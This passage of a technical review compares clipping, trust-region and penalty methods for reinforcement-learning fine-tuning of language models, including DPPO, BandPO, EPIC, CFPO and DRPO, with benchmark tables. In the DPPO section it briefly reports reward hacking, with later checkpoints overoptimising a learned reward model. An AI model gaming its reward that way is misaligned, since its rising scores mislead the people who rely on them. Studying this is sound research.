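| DAPO | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0.64 to 1 |
| DPPO, κ = 0.15 | 1 ± κ/π_old | 0 to 0.16 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| BandPO with KL, κ = 0.05 | Solved numerically | 0.00002 to 0.078 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| RIPO, κ = 0.02 | 1 ± √(κ/π_old) | 0 to 0.024 | 0.67 to 0.93 |

The new methods greatly loosen the limits on rare tokens but only slightly tighten those on common tokens. Qi and colleagues used κ = 0.2 for total variation in most of their larger runs. At that setting, DPPO's lower limit is looser than PPO's for every token, and even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would be allowed. The gains in those runs therefore probably come more from loosening the limits on rare tokens than from restraining common ones.

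The BandPO experiments used the KL version with GRPO's advantages. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with DAPO's limits | BandPO, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored slightly below GRPO with DAPO's limits when κ was 0.03 or 0.10, so its lead there depended on the choice of κ. BandPO's policy ended with an entropy of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for ordinary GRPO, which fits the claim that fixed limits suppress exploration.

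### The DPPO experiments

Qi and colleagues first used the 1,460 solvable problems from the critic experiments, on which a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. DPPO came close to 100%. Training without a mask collapsed, and so did CISPO. In both cases, the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities grew as training went on. Low learning rates were therefore not enough to keep training stable.

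The choice of denominator also mattered. Training collapsed with a version of PPO's clip that measured the ratio from recomputed probabilities, and it also collapsed with DPPO when that was the only change.

To find the cause, they went back to training without a mask and blocked only updates where the token had a negative advantage and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 from the sampler's value. This stabilised training, even though falls of more than 0.5 accounted for at most 0.5% of updates. Training was not stable when they raised the threshold to 0.8 or measured the fall from recomputed probabilities. The researchers suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability may damage what it has already learned.

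This result supports having a limit, but it does not show that a ratio is the wrong way to set one. If a probability falls by 0.5, the ratio is always 0.5 or less, so PPO's ordinary lower limit of 0.8 would block the same updates if it used the sampler's probabilities.

The larger tests covered five set-ups with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. All the methods used the sampler's probabilities, so the comparison of masks is fairer. In every set-up, DPPO learned faster and finished with a higher score than GRPO with a raised upper limit. GRPO collapsed in one set-up and CISPO in another. DPPO without routing replay also beat the other methods when they used it. Capping the weights had made training less stable in the small test, but the larger runs used a cap of 5 by default.

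CISPO's collapses conflict with a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, cited in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, which found that CISPO had the best final performance of the recent algorithms it compared. Differences in numerical mismatch or in the age of the samples might explain the disagreement, but neither paper isolates the cause.

Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a learned reward model of 8 billion parameters. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They then evaluated a Qwen3-4B model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following that also reports a win rate adjusted for response length.

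| Model | Reward at step 150 | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. A better trust region controls each update and helps the policy reach high rewards sooner, but it doesn't correct the reward model, so overoptimisation can also happen sooner.

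### Ratios for the text so far

A token's ratio ignores the fact that the new policy may be more or less likely to have written the preceding text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, account for this with the prefix ratio, the product of all the token ratios up to and including the current one:

ρ_t^pre = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_t

Using it to reweight the old policy's samples in the performance difference lemma gives an exact result:

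J(π) − J(π_old) = E_old[ Σ_t ρ_t^pre A_old(s_t, a_t) ]

The surrogate's error disappears, but the product brings back the extreme variance that the surrogate was designed to avoid. EPIC therefore uses the geometric mean, (ρ_t^pre)^{1/t}, as the weight, which is no longer the exact correction. It derives its clip limits from

ρ_t^pre − 1 − log ρ_t^pre ≤ tκ / p_t

where p_t is the geometric mean of the old probabilities of the tokens so far. The left-hand side has the same form as the k3 estimator, and its average under the old policy is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes of that length.

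The upper limit uses κ = 0.002. If p_t is 0.5, the geometric mean can reach about 1.09 at the first token but only 1.008 at the hundredth. If a policy made each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole passage would become about 14,000 times as likely. PPO would leave this change unclipped because every token stays within its clip range, but EPIC would clip it.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with an update depth of eight, which made the later updates strongly off-policy. The table shows average accuracy on four competitions over three runs.

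| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| GSPO | 32.8% |
| RIPO | 33.0% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

For each run, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best average on these same competitions, which inflates all the scores. The other methods used their published default limits, which may not suit such old samples. The comparison did not include DPPO. In a separate comparison, EPIC scored 38.1% and used far less processor memory than GRPO with two forms of routing replay, which scored 36.8% and 36.4%.

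### Penalties in place of clipping

Clipping cannot pull back a ratio that has already gone too far. Simple policy optimisation (SPO), first proposed for simulated control tasks, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

ρ_t A_t − ( |A_t| / (2ε) ) (ρ_t − 1)²

This expression is largest at ρ_t = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at ρ_t = 1 − ε for a negative one, which are PPO's clipping limits. Beyond these limits, the gradient changes sign. With A_t = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and −1.5 at 1.5.

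Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied this penalty to language models as CFPO. They trained 80 models on mathematics, varying the number of passes over each batch. CFPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, but CFPO scored lower on the easier GSM8K problems for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Among models without instruction tuning, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes, except for the 7-billion-parameter model, where it collapsed at 16. CFPO failed at 16 passes for two of the three sizes, so the penalty delayed the instability but did not remove it.

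The differences were larger with a learned reward model. The table compares CFPO with a clipped version of RLOO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Measure | Before RL | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| Length-adjusted win rate | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average on six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

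RLOO's responses grew longer during training, while CFPO's stayed about the same length. CFPO also raised the reward more slowly, so some of its advantage may come from having optimised less against the reward model. Comparing the two at equal reward, or at equal divergence from π_ref, would help to test this.

SPO's penalty still depends on the ratio. At ε = 0.2, a rare token with a ratio of 100 and a positive advantage has its gradient multiplied by 1 − 99/0.2 = −494, before the usual weighting by the ratio itself. Yao and colleagues multiply the penalty by the token's old probability:

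ρ_t A_t − ( |A_t| / (2κ) ) π_old(a_t | s_t) (ρ_t − 1)²

This method, DRPO, places the best value at DPPO's limit. For a token whose probability moves from 0.0001 to 0.01, the multiplier at κ = 0.2 is 1 − 0.0099/0.2 = 0.95, so training on that token continues almost normally. SAPO, from the Qwen team, instead reduces gradients through a smooth gate.

In six mathematics set-ups, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of GRPO, SPO and DPPO. Training without a trust region was sometimes strong, and a mask or ratio penalty sometimes made results worse. But training without a trust region lost accuracy in three of the six set-ups, and the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. These results weaken the claim by Qi and colleagues that a trust region is essential for stability, but support their view that training without one is unreliable.

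### Evidence from outside the original teams

The favourable results for DPPO, BandPO, EPIC, CFPO and DRPO all come from the teams that proposed those methods. Yao and colleagues also tested DPPO, but their paper shares four authors with the original. Retests can change the ranking. Cai and colleagues reported that RIPO improved on GRPO by up to 60% on one competition, yet the EPIC paper, from an overlapping group, ranked it below DAPO. Outside tests in the BandPO paper support DAPO's higher limit on three of four models, and GSPO scored about four points above GRPO in the EPIC tests.

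Developers have not settled on one method either. According to the EPIC paper, Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet, all released in 2026, were trained with GSPO, which clips one ratio for the whole response, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 were still trained with GRPO, which clips a ratio for each token.
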